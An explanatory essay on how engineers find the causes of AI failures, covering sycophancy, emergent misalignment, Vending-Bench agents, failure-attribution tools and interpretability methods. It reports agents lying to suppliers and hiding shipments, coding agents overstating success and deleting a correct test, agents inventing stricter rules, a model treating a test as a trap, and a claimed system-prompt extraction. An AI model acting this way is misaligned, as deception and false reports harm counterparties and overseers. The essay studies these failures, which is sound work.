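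By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT gives the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May its staff were still trying to fully understand what had gone wrong. They could end the failure without a complete explanation because they had kept a version that worked.

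Another possible explanation is the system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that might have caused the flattery. This comparison can't show that the original prompt caused it, since OpenAI had changed the prompt on the Sunday to suppress the behaviour.

OpenAI had anticipated sycophancy as a type of failure, but did not foresee that this update to GPT-4o would produce it. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that OpenAI's published specification for how models should behave had an entire section against sycophancy.

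### Harmful answers outside the subject of training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a side effect that, unlike flattery from the thumbs-up signal, had no obvious connection with the training. They fine-tuned language models, or trained them further on a small specialised set of examples, using answers to programming requests that contained code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

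Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Models they fine-tuned on secure code did not develop the problem, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Models they fine-tuned on insecure code written for a legitimate educational purpose did not develop it either. The second control is more informative because those models also learned to produce vulnerable code. The harm apparently came from learning to give people bad code without a good reason. Perhaps the training strengthened a general tendency to act against the user, which then affected answers on other subjects. Researchers have since looked for such a tendency inside the networks.

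Later experiments got similar results without any code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three versions of one model, one fine-tuned on medicine, one on finance and one on sport. Each version answered 168 questions from outside its training subject eight times, for a total of 1,344 answers. The medical version gave 360 misaligned answers (26.8 per cent), the financial one 464 (34.5 per cent) and the sports one 367 (27.3 per cent).

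They also took ten pairs of answers and measured how fine-tuning had changed the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the acceptable one. In nine pairs, the misaligned answer had become relatively more likely in all three models. The medical model had written these answers, so the other two had become more inclined towards answers that neither of them wrote. This suggests that the three kinds of training changed the model in a similar way, though ten pairs are few and all three versions started from the same base model.

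Nobody had forecast emergent misalignment, but researchers now know how to produce it and can estimate how often it will appear. They still cannot predict which answers will be bad. Most of these models' answers were acceptable, so a developer who asked only a few unrelated questions could easily miss the problem.

### Agents running a vending machine

An agent can break down during a long task even if it does each step well. Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents, tested this in *Vending-Bench* with a simulated business that almost anyone could run. Each agent started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. It had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices, and tell a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated daily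 sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

Each model was supposed to run the business five times. The score was the final net worth, which included unsold stock.

| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
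| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

One person with no prior knowledge of the task worked on it for five hours and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on average, but sold nothing in its worst run.

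The breakdowns usually began when an agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had. The agent received an email with the expected delivery date, and on that morning it told a second agent to fill the machine. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead searched for a support team that did not exist, announced that it was closing the business, and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead. An agent using o3-mini typed out the names of its tools instead of calling them for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that had in fact arrived, and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second.

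The first mistake is easy to find in these traces, but it is harder to explain why hundreds of useless messages followed such a small one. One plausible reason, which Backlund and Petersson did not test, is that a language model continues the text it is given, so once that text is mostly alarmed emails, another alarmed email becomes likely. Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared the business a failure and produced little of use for about 800 messages, then noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

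Backlund and Petersson concluded that a full memory could not explain the breakdowns by itself. The software showed the model only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, so the agent lost older events unless it had saved them in its notes. The researchers compared the average day on which each model's memory filled with the average day on which its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full.

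The correlation is weak support for this conclusion because it depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model's average and worst results are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run. The correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81, but this would not prove that memory was to blame either. A model that writes more each simulated day fills its memory in fewer days, and it would also break down in fewer days if breakdowns tended to come after a certain number of messages.

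Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini agents with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. If the agents had failed because they were losing old events from memory, more memory should have helped. The extra text may itself have hurt performance, since language models often work less well when they have more to read.

### How newer agents do

Andon Labs has since made the task harder. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run the business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries may be late and customers may demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders, and their score is only their final bank balance, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from the first version.

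Collapse is no longer the main problem for the best models. When Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017, Andon Labs commented that the best models no longer struggled with long-term coherence (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*). The top score has since roughly doubled. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, put Gemini 4 Carbon first in mid-November with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Andon Labs reports that the leading models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. They still earn far less than the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could make, according to Epoch AI's results page, *Vending-Bench 2*.

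Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, with $9,628, and had a new problem, because it recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it bargained so weakly that it paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the low score. Excessive suspicion does less damage than a collapse, since the business still ended the year with almost twenty times its starting money.

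### When an agent's record departs from the facts

The delivery mistake in Vending-Bench is an example of state drift, in which an agent's picture of its task stops matching reality. An agent has no continuous view of the world, so at each step the model relies on a record of earlier messages, tool results and notes to choose an action. If the drinks are recorded as delivered when they are still on a lorry, later steps build on that mistake, and the model treats a correct error message from a tool as a new problem. Claude Code had a similar problem in spring 2026, but there a software bug was deleting part of the record. State drift can happen even when the record is intact, if the model misreads it or fails to update it.

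Final scores do not show where the drift began. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent vending benchmark, makes the general point that they reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, February 2026) examines complete traces instead. An agent using OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. GPT-5 then read each trace, without being told whether the task had succeeded, and marked whether the agent had violated any of six requirements. One requirement was to keep a consistent account of the state of the task.

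GPT-5 flagged an inconsistent account in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. Those percentages correspond to the following numbers of runs:

| Agent's account of the task | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 10 | 6 |
| Consistent | 9 | 25 |

The agent therefore succeeded in 38 per cent of the runs with an inconsistent account and 74 per cent of the others. Tool errors showed the opposite pattern, as GPT-5 flagged them in 45 per cent of successful runs and 32 per cent of failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these errors are often minor and recoverable, whereas drift builds up unnoticed. This makes sense, because a failed tool call usually returns an error message, but nothing warns an agent that its notes are out of date.

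The evidence is thin, though. The paper reports 31 successes and 19 failures on this benchmark in one place, but 28 and 22 in another, and moving three runs in so small a table could change the percentages noticeably. Chaduvula and colleagues write that inconsistency reduces the probability of success by 49 per cent, but they observed only a correlation. A complicated request might cause both inconsistency and failure. GPT-5 may also have judged the earlier steps of a trace more harshly because it guessed from the later part that the task was going badly.

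Chaduvula and colleagues found no such link in a second set of 33 tasks, from a web-search benchmark called AssistantBench. The agent, this time using GPT-4.1, succeeded twice, and GPT-5 flagged inconsistency in 45 per cent of the failures and in one of the two successes. The researchers conclude that choosing the wrong tool was the decisive mistake on these tasks, because GPT-5 flagged it in 48 per cent of failures and in neither success. But with only two successes, the chance that neither would be flagged is more than one in four even if the choice of tool made no difference.

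### Splitting errors into consistent and inconsistent parts

If an agent does the same job thirty times, it may fail in the same way every time or in many different ways. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They wanted to know whether very capable systems would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

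Their starting point is a standard formula in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual results around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and approaches 1 if the results vary but are right on average.

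For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded a 1 for every automatic test that the model's code passed and a 0 for every test it failed. If the code passes a given test with probability p, the average result is p and the correct result is 1, so bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, the probability of failing.

| Runs that pass the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
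|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probability a model gives each possible answer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

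In every setting, incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty alone could have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about as accurate. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign of incoherence than a cause of it.

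Model size had mixed effects. On easy general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were at least as incoherent, although Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

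Operators can reduce inconsistent errors without knowing what causes them. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, to about 1/32 with 32 answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is much harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually cannot send an email or delete a file 32 times and average the results.

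### Whether the split forecasts accidents

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI systems will sometimes misbehave unpredictably, causing something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measurements support only a weaker claim.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, so it can rise while inconsistent errors become rarer. If a model's total error falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and its incoherence rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the inconsistent part still falls from 0.10 to 0.018. For a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence equals the pass rate, as the table shows, so a model that gets better at the test must become more "incoherent" on it. This makes comparisons between strong and weak models harder to interpret, but it does not explain the results on reasoning length, where longer attempts were about as accurate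 as shorter ones.

High variance also does not rule out a common direction in a model's bad actions. Suppose a model with emergent misalignment gives a harmful answer to any question 27 per cent of the time. If researchers scored its answers as pass or fail, its incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, would be 73 per cent. Yet the harmful answers might all be hostile to the user in the same way.

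Hägele and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect incoherence. The first is that a language model traces a path through a huge space of possible states, and only a vanishingly small share of the systems that could do this would optimize for a fixed goal. The second is that small variations tend to accumulate along the path unless something corrects them, which fits what happened in Vending-Bench. The first reason is weak by itself, because programs that add correctly are also a vanishingly small share of possible programs, yet programmers write them every day. The likelihood of incoherence depends on which systems training tends to produce, and the paper does not investigate the mechanism.

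Hägele and colleagues raise the most important limitation themselves. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they think the models had been trained towards roughly the right objective. They worry that if the training objective is wrong, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. OpenAI's sycophantic update looks like a mild case of this, since its reward signals favoured agreeable answers and the model became more agreeable.

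Newer vending agents may be another. The agent in Vending-Bench 2 is told that only its bank balance will count. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers to get lower prices. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. The agents of early 2025 had failed because they lost track of a delivery, while Opus 5.5 tracked its prices well enough to falsify each one by nearly the same percentage.

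## Finding the cause from records and repeated runs

Andon Labs could tell that Opus 5.5 had falsified its prices because it had the agent's trace, the record of its messages, tool calls and results. It didn't need the model's weights. Most people who have to explain an AI failure don't have the weights, because they rent the model from another company, and those who do have them can't find the cause simply by reading them. They can still work as engineers do with any machine they can't open, by noticing the failure, making it happen again, finding the step where the run went wrong, changing one thing at a time, and checking that a fix removes the failure.

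### Noticing the failure

A wrong answer in good prose is easier to miss than a crash. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access in return. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to label the conversations, and it marked 62,557 of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79 per cent of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12 per cent the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. A company that looked only for complaints and corrections would therefore find about one failure in eight. In the most common invisible failures, the user abruptly left, the model gave a plausible answer to a different question, or the user accepted a confident wrong answer.

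The figure is as high as 79 per cent partly because the user sent only one message in 63 per cent of the conversations, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50 per cent.

The labels are also less certain than they look. To check them, Potts and Sudhof had GPT-5.4 label 10,000 of the conversations as well, and the two models agreed on 94 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

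κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ between the two models was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But both models were reading a short list of signals that AI models had already extracted from the conversations, such as "user expresses frustration". When they read the actual conversations, κ fell to 0.62. Two annotators who read the same list will tend to agree even where the list is wrong.

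Potts and Sudhof then took 2,000 single-message conversations and had four newer models answer them, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers and could object to them. Opus 4.6 also judged its own answers and may miss mistakes of the kind it makes, so the true failure rate could be higher, but the fall is large enough to be real.

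Agents are poor at noticing their own failures. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. The agents completed 95 per cent of requests given one at a time, but 51 per cent of those given in chains. They typically declared a request done once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake. After a missed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, the agents were right 53 per cent of the time. Telling them "that's wrong" once after a failed request, and giving them one chance to repair it, raised completion in the chains to 59 per cent. Operators therefore need a way to detect failures that doesn't depend on the user's complaints or the agent's opinion of its own work.

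### Reproducing it

A single failed run may mean that the task is too hard for any current model, that it is too hard for this one, or that this model can do it but happened to fail this time. An engineer can often tell which by running the task again with the same model and with others. If the same model fails all 20 reruns, the task is probably too hard for it. If it succeeds in 13 of them, something that varies between runs caused the original failure.

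Replays vary even when nothing has changed, partly because a busy server can compute slightly different numbers from the same request. Suppose an agent fails in one run in ten. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n replays is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41 per cent for five replays. An engineer would need 29 replays for a 95 per cent chance, so a few successful replays don't show that a customer's complaint was mistaken.

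Assunção (2026) argues in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that researchers have confused bad runs with hard tasks. Some programs read the first part of a coding agent's trace and predict whether the run will fail. Their usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gets 0.5. These programs reached about 0.62. Predictions based only on how hard other models had found the same issue reached 0.92. Once Assunção allowed for the difficulty of the issue and the ability of the model, the trace did not improve the predictions.

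The public results behind these tests contain one attempt by each model at each issue, which makes models look more specialised than they are. If ten identical models each had a random 50 per cent chance of solving any issue, at least one would succeed on 99.9 per cent of issues. Nearly every issue would seem to have a model suited to it, even though ten attempts by one model would do just as well. In Assunção's data, the apparent benefit of choosing the right model for each issue was no larger than chance would produce. A small pilot with repeated runs found that the same model often solved an issue in some runs and failed it in others. Retrying can fix those failures, but not failures on issues the model never solves.

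### Locating the step

A trace may contain hundreds of messages, and the last error often results from an earlier one. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step at which correcting a mistake would have made the run succeed. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time.

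Language models have improved since then, and so have the methods. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which uses the descriptions of an agent's tools and the policies the agent is supposed to follow to derive rules that a computer can check. A rule for an airline agent might require the customer's consent before any cancellation. The program checks the rules that apply at each step and logs every violation with the evidence for it. A language model then uses the log to choose the critical step, rather than relying on its impression of the whole trace. On 115 failed runs that researchers had annotated by hand, AgentRx's accuracy in locating the failure was 23.6 percentage points higher than the baseline's.

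AgentRx looks for the first step from which the run could not recover, which may differ from the step that Who&When calls decisive. In Vending-Bench's shortest run, the decisive step under Who&When's definition was probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempt to restock before the goods had arrived. The first unrecoverable step came later, perhaps when the model announced that it was closing the business. Engineers need the early step to prevent the first mistake and the later one to build in a way of recovering.

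### Sorting thousands of failures

Operators with thousands of failures can't study each trace, so they look for patterns. NVIDIA released a free program for this, AutoFA, in November 2026. *AutoFA* (2026), an account from a forum for Korean users of the machine-learning library PyTorch, explains that the program assigns each failure a single label from a fixed list of known causes. It also uses a coding agent, which reads traces, looks for patterns that aren't on the list and writes a short Python program to detect each one. Engineers can run these detectors again on the next version of the model to see whether those failures have become rarer.

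One of NVIDIA's examples comes from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. The company's model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had to name the line that always stayed above the others. It noted correctly that the blue line overtakes the yellow one, so no line stays on top. Then it reasoned that the answer to a benchmark question like this is usually a line, and it answered yellow in all three attempts. NVIDIA attributed 21 per cent of the model's failures on CharXiv, and 26 and 12 per cent of its failures on two other visual benchmarks, to this habit of filling gaps with the kind of answer a test usually requires.

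In another example, GLM-5.3 had to let users of a scripting language replace one letter in a piece of text. The instructions didn't cover negative positions, which in that language count back from the end. The agent saw that the language forbade them when changing lists and decided that text must follow the same rule. It later wrote a test that correctly expected a negative position to work, concluded that the test was wrong and deleted it. The benchmark's hidden test checked this case. Kimi K3 invented the same rule on the same task. Invented rules that were stricter than the instructions accounted for 9 of GLM-5.3's 35 failures and 10 of Kimi K3's 47.

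These patterns are much more specific than the fixed labels. Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that the label "observation failure" covered 89 per cent of failures on BabyVision, one of the visual benchmarks. Such a label groups failures by what they look like, which doesn't show what caused them or how to fix them. It would also mislead in a case like the chart question, where the model read the chart correctly but its answer looked like a misreading.

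Even a specific pattern only suggests a cause. NVIDIA suspects that the model fills gaps because its training data on charts almost never gave "none" or "unknown" as the right answer. If so, training on examples with those answers should make it do this less often, while adding more ordinary chart questions should not. The explanation is a reasonable guess until somebody tests it this way.

NVIDIA compared AutoFA with a coding agent that wrote its detectors in a single pass, using 4,110 failures of the Nemotron model. AutoFA produced 31 patterns that met NVIDIA's standards for usefulness, and the coding agent produced one. This is weak evidence of how well AutoFA would work elsewhere, because NVIDIA chose both the failures and the judge, and the program is still a research preview.

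Errors in answer keys and grading programs caused some of the recorded failures. Barlark reports that 11 per cent of the CharXiv failures came from wrong answers in the benchmark's key. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, *AutoFA* reports 62 failures in which the judge found that the grading program had rejected a correct answer, all from the same ten problems. A developer who treated these as the model's mistakes might train it to stop giving correct answers.

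But it is also easy to blame the benchmark wrongly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang tested how well people and AI judges separate an agent's failures from faults in the task, such as an ambiguous specification or a test that sometimes fails for no reason. Human annotators reached a κ of 0.929 and the best automated judge 0.833. Weaker judges blamed the task too often, which would lead a developer to overestimate the agent.

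### What written reasoning leaves out

The chart example is convincing because the model wrote down why it answered yellow. Many agents' traces contain reasoning like this, and reading it is often the quickest way to form a hypothesis. But the model generated this text, and its answer may have depended on something the text doesn't mention. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that such reasoning can differ from what drove an agent's behaviour, especially when tool results or changes to its memory dominate later decisions. They recommend matching each stated intention to the action that followed and the result the tool returned.

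An engineer can also test the reasoning directly. In the chart example, the engineer would delete the sentence about what benchmark questions expect and have the model continue from that point many times. If it still answered yellow just as often, the sentence probably did not lead to the answer.

An agent's final report on its work is weaker evidence than a log of its tool calls, which ordinary software writes while the agent works. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) examined real conversations in which a coding agent had admitted that an earlier report was false or unsupported. Most often the agent had overstated its success. In other cases it had misreported what it saw, cited evidence that didn't support its claim or given a faulty technical explanation. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out the problem. Because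 the study covers only cases that came to light, it is a better guide to what false reports look like than to how many go unnoticed.

Written reasoning may also become scarcer. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. If it does become scarcer, investigators will have a record of what a model did but less evidence of why, unless interpretability can find that evidence inside the network.

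### Sufficient and necessary causes

To show that something caused a failure, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The simplest way is the "but-for" test, which counts A as a cause of B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. The test gives the wrong answer when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, give the standard example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match, so under the test neither match caused the fire.

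Suppose an agent sends a refund to the wrong customer. Its notes contained an out-of-date customer number, the customer's email was ambiguous, and the payment tool did not require confirmation. The engineers rerun the task with different combinations of these conditions.

| Old number in notes | Ambiguous email | No confirmation | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | wrong |
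| yes | no | yes | wrong |
| no | no | yes | right |
| yes | yes | no | right |

An engineer who corrected only the notes would still get a wrong refund, and might conclude that the notes had nothing to do with it. Clarifying only the email would be equally misleading. Changing one factor at a time is a good way to start, but it misses causes when each is enough to produce the failure on its own.

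*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of conditions that produces the failure when all other conditions are absent. The refund has two: the old number with no confirmation, and the ambiguous email with no confirmation. A necessary explanation is a smallest set of conditions whose removal from the original situation prevents the failure. The refund also has two of these: the missing confirmation by itself, and the old number together with the ambiguous email.

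Engineers can reproduce a failure by keeping a sufficient set of conditions in place, and prevent it by removing a necessary set. Removing a sufficient set doesn't always prevent the failure, because another sufficient set may remain. Yaacov and colleagues also calculate each condition's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary set that contains it. The missing confirmation scores 1 and the other two conditions score ½ each, so if the engineers can make only one change, they should add the confirmation.

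Yaacov and colleagues tried this on simulated cars that a neural network steered around obstacles. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the collision, and so were obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone didn't prevent that collision, but removing 1 and 3 together did. The method treats the network as a black box and only needs to rerun the simulation, but it may need many runs because 19 obstacles have 524,288 possible subsets. Trying small subsets first took between 286 and 3,169 runs, depending on the track, and using estimated responsibilities to guide the search cut this to between 110 and 2,305.

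This work assumes that the same scene always produces the same result. Agents that use language models can produce different results from the same scene, so each "wrong" or "right" in the refund table would be a failure rate. If an agent fails 60 per cent of the time whatever the engineers do, one run before a change and one after will show a failure followed by a success 24 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.4), and the change will seem to have worked. With 20 runs before the change and 20 after, a drop from 12 failures to 3 would be good evidence that it worked, since chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

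The definition of a necessary explanation also requires only that the system stop failing in the same way. A car that now hits obstacle 9 instead of obstacle 6 meets this requirement. Similarly, most of Brian's repairs to Minsky's Robin prevented the failure he had just diagnosed, but Robin still failed in other ways.

### Confirming the cause with a fix

Engineers can guard against new failures by testing more than the case they repaired. NVIDIA (2026) describes tools that turn failures from real use into tests. *輝達 NeMo 強化 AI 代理除錯效率 自動測試揪出模型漏洞* (林, 2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, gives the example of an agent that sent messages without asking the user to confirm them. The developer writes a test for this failure, then changes the agent's instructions so that it may only prepare the message. NVIDIA's procedure accepts the change only if the agent improves both on the tests the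 developer used and on others set aside beforehand. A change that helps only on the first group has probably been fitted to those cases.

In another example, an agent that helped to design car doors kept putting a tool's settings in the wrong place. The developers added a step to check the settings, and the number of wrong ones fell from 142 to zero. The agent's overall score rose by 28 per cent, and it made 35 per cent fewer tool calls per run. This suggests that the misplaced settings caused many of the agent's problems, but it doesn't explain why the model misplaced them.

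A fix can also work when the diagnosis is wrong or missing. The K2-Horizon team got past its worst loss spike by returning to an earlier checkpoint, but never identified the cause. To test a diagnosis, engineers can put the suspected fault back and see whether the failure returns. In the refund example, they would remove the confirmation step again. If the diagnosis is right, wrong refunds should return to their old rate.

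The number of runs needed to test a fix depends on how often the agent failed before it. If the agent failed in 30 per cent of runs, ten successes in a row after the change are encouraging, because without any improvement they would happen less than 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰). If it failed in one run in a hundred, ten successes in a row are almost worthless as evidence, because the agent would have managed them about nine times out of ten without the fix.

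## Finding the cause inside the network

Repeated runs can show that a fix works, but not why the model needed it. To find out why, researchers have to look at the weights, the training data or the activations, which are the numbers a network's units produce as it processes an input.

### Features and attribution graphs

A single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated subjects, so examining units one at a time explains little. Researchers think this happens because the network represents more concepts than it has units, with each concept stored as a direction, meaning a pattern across many units. For example, two units can represent three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart. The concepts are easy to tell apart as long as only one is present at a time.

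A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to recover these directions. In a basic version, it takes the activations a from one layer, computes a long list f of feature strengths, and uses the list to rebuild the activations as â:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b)

â = W₂f

Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to minimise

|a − â|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, so nearly all strengths are zero for any given input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active, so the name is an interpretation and may be wrong.

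A sparse autoencoder shows what a layer's activations contain but not how the network calculated them. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, therefore uses transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoders' features take the place of the layer's units in a "replacement model" that approximates the original.

For a single prompt, the team then draws an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible next tokens. Each arrow has a strength:

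arrow from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The arrows into a feature add up to its total input because the team holds the attention layers, which move information between tokens, fixed at their values for that prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

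Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

### Switching a suspected cause off

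An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change a feature's strength in the original model and watch what happens. The usual method, called steering, adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations:

new a = a + c × d

A positive c amplifies the feature and a negative c suppresses it. When Lindsey's team suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to name California's capital.

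The results of such tests are not always as clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using some features for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the output changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the output was 91.

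Steering a network strongly enough in almost any direction will disrupt it, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence by itself. Researchers also need to check that the steered answers still make sense and that random directions don't have the same effect.

### Why bad advice made GPT-4o malicious

OpenAI used both comparison and steering to investigate emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad answers about one subject makes it give malicious answers about other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

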